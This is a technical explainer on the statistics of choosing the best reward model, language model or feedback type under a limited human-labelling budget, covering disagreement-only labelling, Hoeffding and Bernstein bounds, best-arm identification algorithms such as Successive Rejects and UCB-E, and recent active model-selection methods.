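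Standard sample-size calculators can underestimate how many items a paired test needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala) examines a shortcut that adjusts an unpaired measure of the difference for correlation. For close comparisons, the shortcut gives only half the number of items needed, and widely used tools reproduce the error. Kotawala also found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings were unresolved on one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

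When several candidates are close, reporting a set of possible winners can be more honest than naming one. *The Leaderboard Lottery* does this with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions while keeping every model's scores on each question together. On data modelled on a later version of the same leaderboard, the reported winner was the true best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task, while the sets included the true best at least 95% of the time. With such a set, a developer could choose between nearly tied candidates by cost or speed rather than by the last few labels.

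### Labelling only the disagreements

When reward models A and B rank a pair the same way, a human label adds a point to both scores or to neither, so it cannot change which model is ahead. The developer can run both models on a large pool of unlabelled pairs, set aside those they rank alike, and send a random sample of the rest to human judges.

In the example, A and B disagree on 15% of pairs, and A is right on two thirds of these. Within this set their agreement rates are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the gap is 1/3 instead of 0.05. With 100 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives

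$$e^{-100\times(1/3)^2/2} = e^{-5.56} \approx 0.004.$$

The exact chance that A matches people on 50 or fewer of the 100 is about 0.0004. To find 100 disagreements, the developer would have to run both models on about 667 unlabelled pairs, which usually takes little compute.

More generally, if two reward models disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, the gap within that set is $\Delta/d$, and the number of labels needed is

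$$n \ge \frac{2d^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac1\delta.$$

For A and B and an error probability of 0.05, this is 54 labels. With a random sample of all pairs, Bernstein's inequality requires 434 labels, of which only about 65 would fall on disagreements. Most of the saving therefore comes from not labeling the other 369 pairs, on which A and B agree. Quinn McNemar's 1947 test for paired proportions also uses only the items on which the two methods differ.

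The sample must be random within the set of disagreements, and the pool must come from the population the reward model will be used on. Labelling only the pairs on which the two scores differ most could favour the wrong model, because A might be right on most of those pairs and wrong on most of the other disagreements.

The figures also assume that there are no ties. If a judge can call two answers equally good, the developer can give both reward models half a point. The bound still holds, but such labels do not separate the models, so the gap within the set is smaller. A reward model can also score two answers equally. Pairs on which only one model has a preference should stay in the set, because a label can still give one model half a point more than the other.

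A developer cannot tell how good the winner is from labels on disagreements alone. If the pairs where both models matched people made up 20% of all pairs instead of 65%, the models' rates of agreement with people would be 0.30 and 0.25, but the results on the disagreements could be the same. A developer who needs to certify the winner has to set aside some labels for a random sample of all pairs.

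### More than two candidates

With many candidates, the simplest extension is to discard only the pairs that every candidate ranks alike. If a share $u$ of pairs remains, every gap within the remaining set is $1/u$ times as large, and the bound becomes

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le (K-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2u^2}\right).$$

If four candidates all agree on 60% of pairs and at least one differs on the other 40%, the number of labels needed for a gap of 0.05 falls from 3,276 to 525. The saving shrinks as candidates are added, because each new one leaves slightly fewer pairs on which they all agree. If 64 candidates all agree on only 10% of pairs, the number falls from 5,712 to 4,626.

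Most of the remaining labels may then go to disagreements between weak candidates. The developer would prefer to label pairs that separate the leaders, but doesn't yet have the labels needed to identify them. Scoring every candidate on only the pairs where A and B disagree can also bias the results. B matches people on only a third of those pairs. A reward model that ranked pairs at random would match people half the time and appear better than B, although its overall agreement rate is only 0.50 and B's is 0.70. Comparing B with any other candidate requires labels on the pairs where those two disagree. Comparing every candidate with every other takes 6 comparisons for four candidates and 2,016 for 64, though one label can serve many of them.

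A developer could instead choose pairs with unequal but known probabilities and divide each score by the probability of choosing that pair. This removes the bias, but a pair that was unlikely to be chosen gets a large weight, which widens the range in Hoeffding's inequality and can cancel the saving.

### Choosing labels as the results come in

Several recent methods use earlier labels to choose which item to label next. None of them selects reward models, but the closest, Model Selector, needs little change to do so. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces it for choosing among classifiers. The method starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being the best. It then requests the label expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best. After each label, it raises the probability of the candidates that predicted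 the label correctly and lowers the probability of the others. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest accuracy on the labelled items.

The size of each update depends on an assumed error rate for the best candidate. At 10%, a correct prediction multiplies a candidate's weight by nine relative to an incorrect one. Okanovic and colleagues found that this can give too much weight to a few labels, and that assuming a higher error rate worked better. In their experiments with more than 1,500 classifiers, the method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The updates should also be smaller with human preferences. If the best reward model matches people on 75% of pairs, as A does, the factor is three.

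Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to chatbots in *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, with a method called LLM Selector. For each chosen prompt, a judge compares every candidate's answer with that of one baseline model, and the method returns the candidate with the highest win rate. To predict which prompts would be informative, it uses ten "weak judges", simple word-sequence models that favour answers resembling those of the other candidates.

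They compared LLM Selector with random choice and four other rules for choosing prompts, using six benchmarks and 151 language models. The four rules favoured prompts with many expected draws, the most certain outcomes, the least certain outcomes, or the greatest expected reduction in the uncertainty of a Bradley–Terry model. To find the best model every time, LLM Selector needed 40% to 58% fewer labelled prompts than the best rival rule on three benchmarks, and about as many on the other three. To find a model within one percentage point of the best win rate, it needed 60% fewer prompts on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, but 7% more on AlpacaEval, another set of user prompts.

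These savings are measured in prompts, not judgements. Labelling one Arena-Hard prompt requires a separate comparison for almost every one of 68 models. This was practical for Durmazkeser and colleagues because they used language models as judges, but it would not be with people. The problem doesn't arise with reward models that are already trained, because one human choice between two answers can be used to score every reward model.

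SELECT-LLM, the successor that Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, describe, is closer to the reward-model case. Its labels are reference answers, and one reference answer scores every candidate. At each step it picks the question on which the likely winners give the least similar answers. If $p_j$ is the current probability that candidate $j$ is the best and $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the answers of candidates $j$ and $k$, it minimises

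$$\sum_j\sum_k p_j\,p_k\,s_{jk}.$$

For reward models, the similarity can be 1 if two candidates rank a pair the same way and 0 otherwise. Let $W$ be the total probability of the candidates that prefer the first answer. The sum is then $W^2+(1-W)^2$, which is smallest when $W$ is one half. The rule therefore picks the pair that divides the likely winners most evenly. With two candidates, it picks pairs that they rank differently. If A and B had become the favourites among four candidates, it would mostly pick pairs that those two rank differently.

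Durmazkeser and colleagues compared SELECT-LLM with five alternatives on 23 datasets, using stored answers from 156 models. The alternatives were random choice, two rules that select for disagreement regardless of which models are likely to win, and two designed to reduce the variance of estimated errors. SELECT-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative on every dataset. The largest savings were 82% for finding the best model and 85% for finding one close to it.

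All three methods define the best model as the one that would score highest if the developer labelled the whole pool, which for SELECT-LLM contained between 200 and 1,000 questions. The winner on such a pool may not be the best over the population the pool came from, so a method that finds it every time can still have a nonzero error probability in the sense used for A to D. The methods also choose questions in response to earlier results and rank models by their scores on those questions. The shared-label bound doesn't cover this, and the theory behind the methods is about how much information their greedy choices gather under an assumed model of the labels. A developer could use one of the methods to find a strong candidate, then compare it with its nearest rival on a fresh random sample of cases where the two disagree.

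If comparisons arrive from users over time, the developer may have to decide whether to request a human label for each one before seeing the next. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) studies this problem for language models, with a budget that covers only a small part of the prompts.

### Dropping models while keeping the questions the same

Pairing can also be combined with early elimination. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) modifies Successive Rejects, an older algorithm that discards the weakest candidate after each of several rounds. The modified version, Synchronized Successive Rejects, gives all the remaining language models the same questions and bases its decisions on paired comparisons. It has no settings to tune, and its guarantee becomes stronger as the models become more similar, which matches the effect of a smaller $v$ for A and B.

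Across 15 standard benchmarks, the method had a lower average error rate than every alternative that Lyu and colleagues tested. It also needed the smallest budget to identify the best model reliably in the worst case. In the lay summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, they say it could cut costs by a factor of three.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* uses similarity differently, by evaluating only some combinations of model and question and predicting the missing scores from patterns in the others. This method found the best option with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. Finished reward models have no missing scores to predict, because each human label is enough to score every candidate on the labeled pair.

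Dropping a weak language model from an evaluation saves money at once, because running it on each further question costs money. But dropping reward model D doesn't by itself save any human labels, because all the candidates share the same ones. It saves labels only if the developer then stops labelling the pairs that A, B and C all rank alike.

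## Is it better to drop weak candidates while labelling is still under way?

Dropping weak candidates early is usually better if there are at least three candidates and each needs its own labels. Finished reward models can all be tested on the same labels, so dropping one saves little. But if people have to judge answers that a particular reward model picked, dropping a weak candidate leaves more labels for the close contenders.

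Suppose there are 20 candidates and 20,000 labels, with one rival 0.05 behind the best candidate and the other 18 0.20 behind. Dropping the weakest candidate at the end of each round lowers the Hoeffding bound on the error probability from 0.082 to about 0.0003. For A to D, the bound falls only from 0.082 to 0.043. Dropping candidates raises the bound if all the rivals are equally close to the best.

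### Which labels an equal split wastes

An equal split of 4,000 labels gives D 1,000, far more than necessary. After 300 labels each, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that D scores at least as high as A to $e^{-300\times0.15^2}$, or about 0.001. The limit for B is still 0.47. The other 700 labels meant for D would be more useful for comparing A with B.

A developer with only two candidates cannot gain by dropping one early, because every label already helps compare the two, and dropping either ends the comparison. The developer could divide the labels unequally between them, but Neyman allocation makes the shares almost equal for yes-or-no scores like those of A and B. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) treats two candidates as a special case that an equal split already solves.

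### Two measures of difficulty

Telling a candidate with gap $\Delta_i$ from the best takes on the order of $1/\Delta_i^2$ labels. Audibert and colleagues add these numbers up to measure how hard the whole choice is:

$$H_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The best candidate's gap is zero, so the formula uses its lead over the second-best candidate. For candidates A to D, $H_1$ is $400+400+100+44 = 944$.

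$H_1$ is roughly the number of labels needed if each candidate gets only as many as its own comparison requires. An equal split gives every candidate as many as the closest rival requires, so it needs roughly $K/\Delta^2$ labels, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. That is 1,600 for A to D, less than twice $H_1$. For the 20 candidates it is 8,000, while $H_1$ is 1,250, so an uneven split can reduce the number of labels needed by a much larger factor.

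The other measure, $H_2$, ranks the candidates from best to worst. If $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the gap of the candidate ranked $i$, then

$$H_2 = \max_i \frac{i}{\Delta_{(i)}^2}.$$

For A to D the largest value comes from B, which has rank 2, and $H_2 = 2/0.0025 = 800$. It is also 800 for the 20 candidates. The two measures are never far apart, because

$$H_2 \le H_1 \le L_K H_2, \qquad L_K = \frac12 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K.$$

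The factor $L_K$ grows about as fast as the logarithm of $K$. It is 1.58 for four candidates and 3.10 for 20.

### Successive Rejects

Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues designed, does not require knowing the gaps. It has $K-1$ phases. In each phase, every remaining candidate gets the same number of new labels, and at the end the method drops the one with the lowest sample mean. The last candidate left is the winner. By the end of phase $k$, each remaining candidate has

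$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{n-K}{L_K\,(K+1-k)} \right\rceil$$

labels in total, where the brackets mean rounding up. With two candidates there is only one phase, and the method is an equal split. With A to D and 4,000 labels, the phases look like this if every candidate performs as expected:

| Phase | Candidates labelled | New labels for each | Total for each | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 631 | 631 | D |
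| 2 | A, B, C | 211 | 842 | C |
| 3 | A, B | 420 | 1,262 | B |

This uses 3,997 labels. A and B finish with 26% more than an equal split would give them.

The scores decide which candidates survive, but Hoeffding's inequality still applies because the developer sets the phase lengths in advance. We can treat each candidate as having a list of scores drawn beforehand, which the developer reads only as far as necessary. The average of the first 842 scores on B's list is defined whether or not B survives to phase 2, and 842 does not depend on any score.

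Now suppose the method drops the best candidate at the end of phase $k$. It has dropped only $k-1$ others by then, so at least one of the $k$ worst candidates is still in. That candidate's sample mean must be at least as high as the best candidate's. The equal-split calculation, with $n_k$ labels each, limits the chance of this for each of the $k$ worst candidates. The union bound then adds up the candidates and the phases:

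$$P(\text{selection error}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ \sum_{i=K+1-k}^{K} e^{-n_k\Delta_{(i)}^2}.$$

For A to D, this sum is 0.043. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that B beats A in phase 3, which is at most $e^{-1262\times0.05^2}$.

The published theorem simplifies the sum further. It replaces every gap in phase $k$ with the smallest one in that phase's sum, $\Delta_{(K+1-k)}$. The phase lengths ensure that $n_k\Delta_{(K+1-k)}^2$ is always at least $(n-K)/(L_K H_2)$, and the double sum has $K(K-1)/2$ terms, so

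$$P(\text{selection error}) \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-K}{L_K H_2}\right).$$

This gives 0.26 for A to D, because it treats all six terms as being as large as B's. The theorem is convenient for studying how the error depends on $n$ and $K$, but a developer willing to assume particular gaps should calculate the sum.

### How much the guarantee improves

The table compares the two examples. For the normal approximations, the best of the 20 candidates has a true mean of 0.75, its close rival 0.70 and the rest 0.55.

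| | A to D, 4,000 labels | 20 candidates, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for an equal split | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Published bound for Successive Rejects | 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Sum inside the proof for Successive Rejects | 0.043 | 0.0003 |
| Normal approximation, equal split | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Normal approximation, Successive Rejects | 0.002 | 0.000003 |

The bounds guarantee a maximum probability of error, and the actual error rate may be lower. With 20 candidates, dropping weak ones during labelling gives the two finalists 3,225 labels each, instead of the 1,000 they would get from an equal split, but the first candidate dropped gets only 323.

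To guarantee an error probability of at most 0.05 for A to D, Successive Rejects needs about 3,800 labels, while an equal split needs 4,796. For the 20 candidates, Successive Rejects needs about 9,100 labels and an equal split about 24,000.

If B, C and D instead all have a true mean of 0.70, the bound with 4,000 labels is 0.25 for an equal split and 0.58 for Successive Rejects. Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, also remark that an equal split is moderately better when all the gaps are equal.

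That remark is based on bounds, and the method with the worse bound can have the lower actual error rate. In the same example, the normal approximation gives an error probability of roughly 0.01 for Successive Rejects and 0.017 for an equal split. Audibert and colleagues simulated a similar case, with 19 rivals all 0.10 behind the best and a budget of 2,000. Successive Rejects made substantially fewer errors than an equal split, as it did in all their other simulations. One reason for the difference between bounds and error rates is that the best candidate is dropped in an early phase only if it scores below all the remaining candidates, while the proof's bound also covers cases in which it scores below only one of them.

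### Sequential Halving and UCB-E

Successive Rejects needs $K-1$ rounds of labelling. Sequential Halving, which Zohar Karnin and colleagues published in 2013, needs only about $\log_2 K$. It divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining candidates after each one. Parupudi and Ghatak give its bound as

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le 3\log_2 K\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{8H_2\log_2 K}\right).$$

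This bound is 4.4 for A to D, so it guarantees nothing. The method is better than this bound indicates. With 4,000 labels, each of the four candidates would get 500 in the first round, and the two survivors would get 1,000 more each. If the survivors keep their first-round scores, adding the Hoeffding terms for the two rounds gives a bound of about 0.030, below the 0.043 for Successive Rejects.

UCB-E, also introduced by Audibert and colleagues, has no rounds at all. The name stands for "upper confidence bound exploration". If candidate $i$ has $n_i$ labels so far, the next label goes to the candidate with the highest value of

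$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{a}{n_i}},$$

where $a$ is a number that the developer sets. A candidate can therefore attract a label by scoring well or by having few labels. When the budget runs out, the candidate with the highest sample mean wins. If $a = \tfrac{25}{36}(n-K)/H_1$, the error probability is at most

$$2nK\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-K}{18H_1}\right).$$

For A to D, this bound is far above 1 with 4,000 labels and falls to 0.05 only with about 300,000. It is of theoretical interest because its exponent contains $H_1$ without the factor $L_K$.

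The larger practical problem is that the right value of $a$ depends on $H_1$, which the developer does not know. Overestimating $H_1$ makes $a$ too small, and a good candidate with unlucky early scores may then never get another label. Audibert and colleagues give an example where the best candidate scores 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while the others always score 0.5. If the best candidate's first $4a$ or so scores are all 0, UCB-E never returns to it, however large the budget. If the developer instead underestimates $H_1$, $a$ is too large and UCB-E spreads the labels too evenly.

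They also tested a version that estimates the difficulty as it runs. It did better than Successive Rejects in all their experiments, but they could not prove a comparable guarantee for it. They suggest that Successive Rejects does worse because it keeps labelling a candidate until the end of the phase even when that candidate is clearly the next to be dropped.

### Dropping a candidate at any moment

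Continuous Rejects removes this delay. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, designed it to drop the candidate with the lowest sample mean as soon as it is far enough behind. The required distance is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\beta}-1,$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction used so far of the labels that Successive Rejects would allow before its next rejection. The distance falls to zero when $\beta$ reaches 1, so Continuous Rejects drops a candidate at that point at the latest. A cautious version, CR-C, measures the distance from the next-lowest sample mean, and a bolder one, CR-A, measures it from the average of all the other remaining candidates.

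The saving for A to D would be modest. If the sample means equalled the true means, D would be 0.05 behind C, and CR-C would drop D after about 91% of the first phase. CR-A would compare D with an average of 0.70 and drop it after about 83%.

Wang and colleagues also tighten the guarantee for Successive Rejects, using the fact that the best candidate is dropped only if it scores below all the others. For three candidates with true means of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the guaranteed rate at which the error shrinks improves from about $e^{-0.16n}$ to $e^{-0.21n}$. This argument cannot improve the guarantee for the last phase, when only one rival is left, and that phase accounts for almost all the risk for A to D.

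The simulations included 55 candidates with yes-or-no scores. One candidate was best, two were about 0.07 behind it, and progressively larger groups were further behind. The table shows the percentage of 40,000 runs in which each method chose wrongly.

| Method | 3,000 samples | 4,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Halving | 10.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Successive Rejects | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
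| CR-C | 7.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| CR-A | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

CR-A made about half as many errors as Successive Rejects at the largest budget. CR-C was slightly better than Successive Rejects at 4,000 and 5,000 samples but worse at 3,000. Splitting 5,000 samples equally would give each candidate about 91 samples. By the normal approximation, the best candidate would then score below each of the two next-best candidates about 16% of the time.

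Wang and colleagues state that with 50 candidates and 5,000 samples, the error is at most 0.0019 for Successive Rejects and 0.0006 for either version of Continuous Rejects. These bounds are not guaranteed, because the researchers apply a rate to a budget of 5,000 that their theorems establish only as the budget grows without limit. By contrast, the sum in the proof of Audibert et al. is valid at any budget.

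### What no method can guarantee

UCB-E avoids the factor $L_K$ only if it is given $H_1$. For some years, many researchers believed that a better method could have an error of about $e^{-n/H}$ on every problem, where $H$ is $H_1$ without the best candidate's term, even if it wasn't given $H_1$. They believed this because, in the fixed-confidence form of the task, a procedure that isn't given $H$ needs about $H\ln(1/\delta)$ samples to reach a small error probability $\delta$.

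Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved the belief wrong. They consider all problems with $H$ up to some limit $a$. If $a$ is at least $11K^2$ and the budget is large enough, then for every method there is at least one such problem on which

$$P(\text{selection error}) \ge \frac16\exp\!\left(-\frac{400\,n}{H\ln K}\right).$$

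Their proof uses only $K$ problems, and the method may be given a full description of all of them. In one, the first candidate is best, with a true mean of 0.5, and the others have means between 0.25 and 0.5. Each of the other problems changes a different candidate's mean from $p$ to $1-p$, making it the best. The problems differ in difficulty, and the method has to divide its labels without being told which problem it is running on. A division that suits one problem leaves too few labels for the comparison that determines the best candidate in another.

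The result means that, apart from constants, Successive Rejects has the best possible worst-case guarantee. The extra factor of $\ln K$ arises from not knowing in advance how hard the problem is, and no method without that knowledge can avoid it on problems with many candidates close to the best. However, the constant of 400 makes the formula useless as a forecast. For A to D with 4,000 labels, it puts the lower limit below $e^{-2000}$. The bound also concerns only one problem among $K$ known ones, as *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) points out, so a method may still do much better on the problem a particular developer faces.

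The result is compatible with the theorem of Balagopalan and colleagues that a fixed budget is no harder than fixed confidence, because their theorem ignores logarithmic factors. Their method, FC2FB, handles the unknown difficulty by using a different error target for each of its fixed-confidence runs, starting with an extremely strict one. It stops any run that uses up its share of the budget and takes its answer from the first run to finish. With 4,000 labels and four candidates, one of their suggested settings gives nine runs of 444 labels each, with targets that rise from $2^{-256}$ to 1/2. Each run then has about 111 labels per candidate, far too few to separate A from B reliably.

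Balagopalan and colleagues do not claim that any fixed-budget method is best on every problem. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that no single method can match the best fixed split of labels on all problems. A developer would need the true means to work out that split.

### Tests on language models and prompts

Several studies have used these methods to choose a language model or a prompt. In these studies, an evaluation means running one model on one question and scoring the answer, usually automatically. Each model needs its own evaluations, so the allocation problem is the same as when each reward model needs its own labels.

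*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* tested UCB-E in 2024, along with a variant that predicts missing scores. On some datasets, an equal split had to cover at least 90% of all combinations of model and question to reliably find the best option. Plain UCB-E worked best when the leading options were well separated, and the variant worked best when they were close.

The datasets differed greatly in difficulty. The sum of inverse squared gaps, $H_1$, was 966 for 154 language models on AlpacaEval, but 107,445 for 205 prompts on a set of school mathematics problems. The sum can also depend heavily on a single candidate. When the researchers removed GPT-4 Turbo from the AlpacaEval models because it was also the judge, the sum rose to 4,462. A developer who borrows $H_1$ from a similar task could therefore easily choose a bad value of $a$.

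Predicted scores can also mislead. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for this with a version of UCB-E called PULSE. For each model, PULSE sums the observed scores and the predicted scores for the remaining questions. It then evaluates the model on a randomly chosen new question and adds the difference between the true and predicted scores, multiplied by the number of untried questions. On average, this correction cancels any bias in the predictions. PULSE also gives the predictions less weight when they seem uninformative.

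PULSE was tested on groups of 1,000 language models, chosen so that the best model led the next by about one to three percentage points, and on larger pools of about 2,200. To find the best model in 95% of runs, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer evaluations than plain UCB-E. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worse than using no predictions.

The theorem for PULSE has the same condition on $a$ as UCB-E, so it involves the unknown $H_1$. Tolochinsky and colleagues set $a=1$ in their experiments. At that value, the theorem's lower limit on the probability of success is negative, so the only support for PULSE comes from the experiments. They also used the scores of about 2,200 older models to learn how the questions relate to one another. A developer collecting human labels for a new purpose might have no similar data.

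All these methods need a budget fixed in advance. GittinsEval, which Xie, He and Cao describe in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (September 2026), can also decide when to stop. It starts with a probability distribution for each candidate's true mean and updates it after each batch of evaluations. It then calculates each candidate's Gittins index, which is the value an alternative would need to have for further evaluation of that candidate to stop being worth its cost. The index is higher if the candidate looks good, its score is uncertain, or evaluating it costs little.

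The next batch goes to the candidate with the highest index, and the process stops when that candidate has already been evaluated on the whole benchmark. The developer can ask for a recommendation at any time. GittinsEval recommends the candidate whose estimated mean minus one standard deviation is highest, which helps avoid picking a candidate based on only a few lucky scores.

Xie and colleagues tested GittinsEval on sets of 103 to 152 candidates and on 57 academic subjects with 1,500 candidates each. Its simple regret was often close to zero after using 1% to 2% of the budget needed to evaluate everything, and its stopping rule usually ended evaluation between 1% and 10%. Its advantage over UCB-E and Synchronized Successive Rejects at low budgets was clearest with 1,500 candidates. On subjects with few questions, methods based on Bayesian optimisation sometimes had lower regret than GittinsEval.

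These percentages may not carry over to a new task. The researchers chose the cost setting after studies on the same benchmarks. With equal costs, this setting equates 100 evaluations with one percentage point of accuracy. The stronger of the two versions of GittinsEval also took its starting distribution from the benchmarks' own average scores, which a developer would not have in advance. The method is proved optimal only for an idealised version that assumes normally distributed scores and must finish evaluating a candidate before recommending it. The method has no equivalent of the Hoeffding bound, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

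### When an equal split is good enough

For two candidates, an equal split is the natural choice. It also makes sense when the developer must order all the labels at once, or when waiting for each round of results would take too long. With 20 candidates, Successive Rejects takes 19 rounds and Sequential Halving about five. If the developer plans to publish an agreement rate for every candidate, the rates for those dropped early would be much less precise than the others.

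Labellers' standards may also drift during a long project. An equal split keeps this from skewing the comparison if the labellers work through all the candidates in mixed order. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving are also fairly safe, because the remaining candidates have received the same number of labels in every round. UCB-E is riskier, since one candidate may get most of its labels in the first week and another in the last.

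If the developer can pause labelling only once, dropping weak candidates at that point still brings much of the benefit. In the 20-candidate example, the developer could give each candidate 500 labels and keep the five with the highest sample means. Splitting the remaining 10,000 labels equally among those five brings each to 2,500. The best candidate can be dropped only if at least four of the 18 weak ones match or beat it, and the chance of that is below one in ten million by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance of then losing to the close rival is at most $e^{-2500\times0.05^2}$, so the bound on the error probability is 0.002, compared with 0.082 for an equal split.

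## What changes when the candidates are types of feedback?

A developer who has not yet trained a reward model may first want to know which type of feedback to collect: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations or corrections. The developer must then use some of the labels to train a reward model for each type and the rest to test those models. With three types, 3,000 labels and a gap of 0.08, training each model on 600 labels leaves 1,200 for testing, which is enough for a useful error bound, but training each on 900 leaves only 300, which is too few. Even a good bound covers only the three trained models, and a different or larger set of training labels could change which type ranks first.

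### Feedback as a choice among options

So far, each label has been a comparison between two outputs. A label can now also be a rating, a demonstration or a correction. In a rating, a person gives one output a number. In a demonstration, they do the task themselves, for example by writing a good answer. In a correction, they improve what the system did.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many types of feedback with one formula. They treat each label as a choice from a set of options $C$, which the person may never see listed. A rule called the grounding, $\psi$, translates each option into behaviour that a reward function $r$ can score. In the simplest case, the probability that the person chooses option $c$ is

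$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option.

For a comparison, the options are the two outputs, and $\beta=1$ gives the Bradley–Terry formula. For a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown. For a correction, they are all the changes the person could have made, and the grounding applies the chosen change to the original behaviour. Ratings are harder to describe this way, and Jeon and colleagues cover only the simplest kind, reward or punishment. People tend to judge a robot against their expectations, so a punishment means the person preferred the behaviour they had expected.

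A label can be more informative when the person had more options. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot should reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal, their choice can show that the rug is bad but not that the goal is good. A demonstration shows both, because the person could also have taken a route that missed the goal. This inference depends on knowing which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing them wrongly when they are unseen can lead to a worse reward function.

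### Six types compared in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six types of feedback: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give a value to a kind of situation) and descriptive preferences (which rank two kinds of situation). They used ten simulated environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They knew the true reward in each environment, so a program could generate the labels.

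Metz and colleagues trained each reward model on 10,000 labels of one type. They then used each model to train a policy, measured the true reward the policy earned, and repeated the process with five sets of labels. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best in the Swimmer environment. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for language models. In some environments, including Swimmer, the policies did much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

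The advantage of descriptions may not carry over to human labels. The program labeled each group of similar moments with their average true reward, which a person could only estimate. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect. They also gave every feedback type the same number of labels, although 10,000 demonstrations would probably take people far longer than 10,000 comparisons.

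### Why the types need a common test

A developer cannot choose a feedback type by comparing how well each model predicts its own kind of label. Metz and colleagues trained the rating and description models to reduce the squared error in a predicted value, and the others to make recorded preferences more probable. A squared error of 0.3 on a ten-point scale and a preference loss of 0.3 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better.

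Turning every label into a right-or-wrong question would not solve the problem, because some questions are easier than others. Metz and colleagues, for example, trained on demonstrations by pairing each one with random behaviour. A reward model could rank nearly all such pairs correctly and still be unable to tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

The developer can instead test all the models on the same held-out comparisons. Agreement scores depend only on how a model orders each pair, so the sample means are comparable, and the bound for shared labels applies.

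This test may favour the model trained on comparisons, especially if the training and test pairs come from the same people and prompts. The advantage is real if the reward model will later rank similar pairs. If the model will instead score a new policy's answers, the test pairs should come from answers like those.

### Dividing the labels between training and testing

Suppose the developer has 3,000 labels at the same price and wants to choose among comparisons, ratings and demonstrations. Training each model on 600 labels uses 1,800 and leaves 1,200 comparisons for the test. If both rivals are at least 0.08 behind the best model, the shared-label bound is

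$$P(\text{selection error}) \le 2e^{-1200\times0.08^2/2} = 0.043.$$

With 900 training labels for each type, only 300 comparisons remain, and the bound rises to 0.77.

The table shows other divisions, assuming a gap of 0.08 in each. The last column adds an invented learning curve, in which a model trained on $t$ labels of the best type has an agreement rate of $0.80 - 2/\sqrt t$.

| Training labels per type | Test comparisons | Bound on the error probability | Best model's agreement rate |
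|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,100 | 0.002 | 0.685 |
| 600 | 1,200 | 0.043 | 0.718 |
| 700 | 900 | 0.112 | 0.724 |
| 800 | 600 | 0.293 | 0.729 |
| 900 | 300 | 0.766 | 0.733 |

To keep the bound at 0.05 or less, the developer needs 1,153 test comparisons and can train each model on at most 615 labels. On this curve, training on 600 labels instead of 900 lowers the best model's agreement rate by 1.5 percentage points. The drop would be larger on a steeper curve.

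A developer who wants a good model and does not need a guarantee may reasonably prefer 900. Suppose the best model and each rival rank 30% of pairs differently. With 300 test comparisons, Bernstein's inequality lowers the bound to 0.13, and the normal approximation gives an error probability of about 0.01. By the same approximation, the average loss from choosing wrongly is at most about 1.1 percentage points, whatever the gaps are, which is less than the 1.5 points gained from the extra training.

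After the test, the developer could also retrain the winner on more labels. If comparisons win, the developer can add the 1,200 test comparisons to the 600 used for training. The retrained model will probably be better, but the bound does not cover it, because it is a new, untested model.

### The bound covers the models, not the types

The bound treats the three trained models as fixed, so it accounts for random variation in the test labels but not in training. Another 600 ratings from the same people would have produced a different rating model, and another random starting point for the same training run could have done so too.

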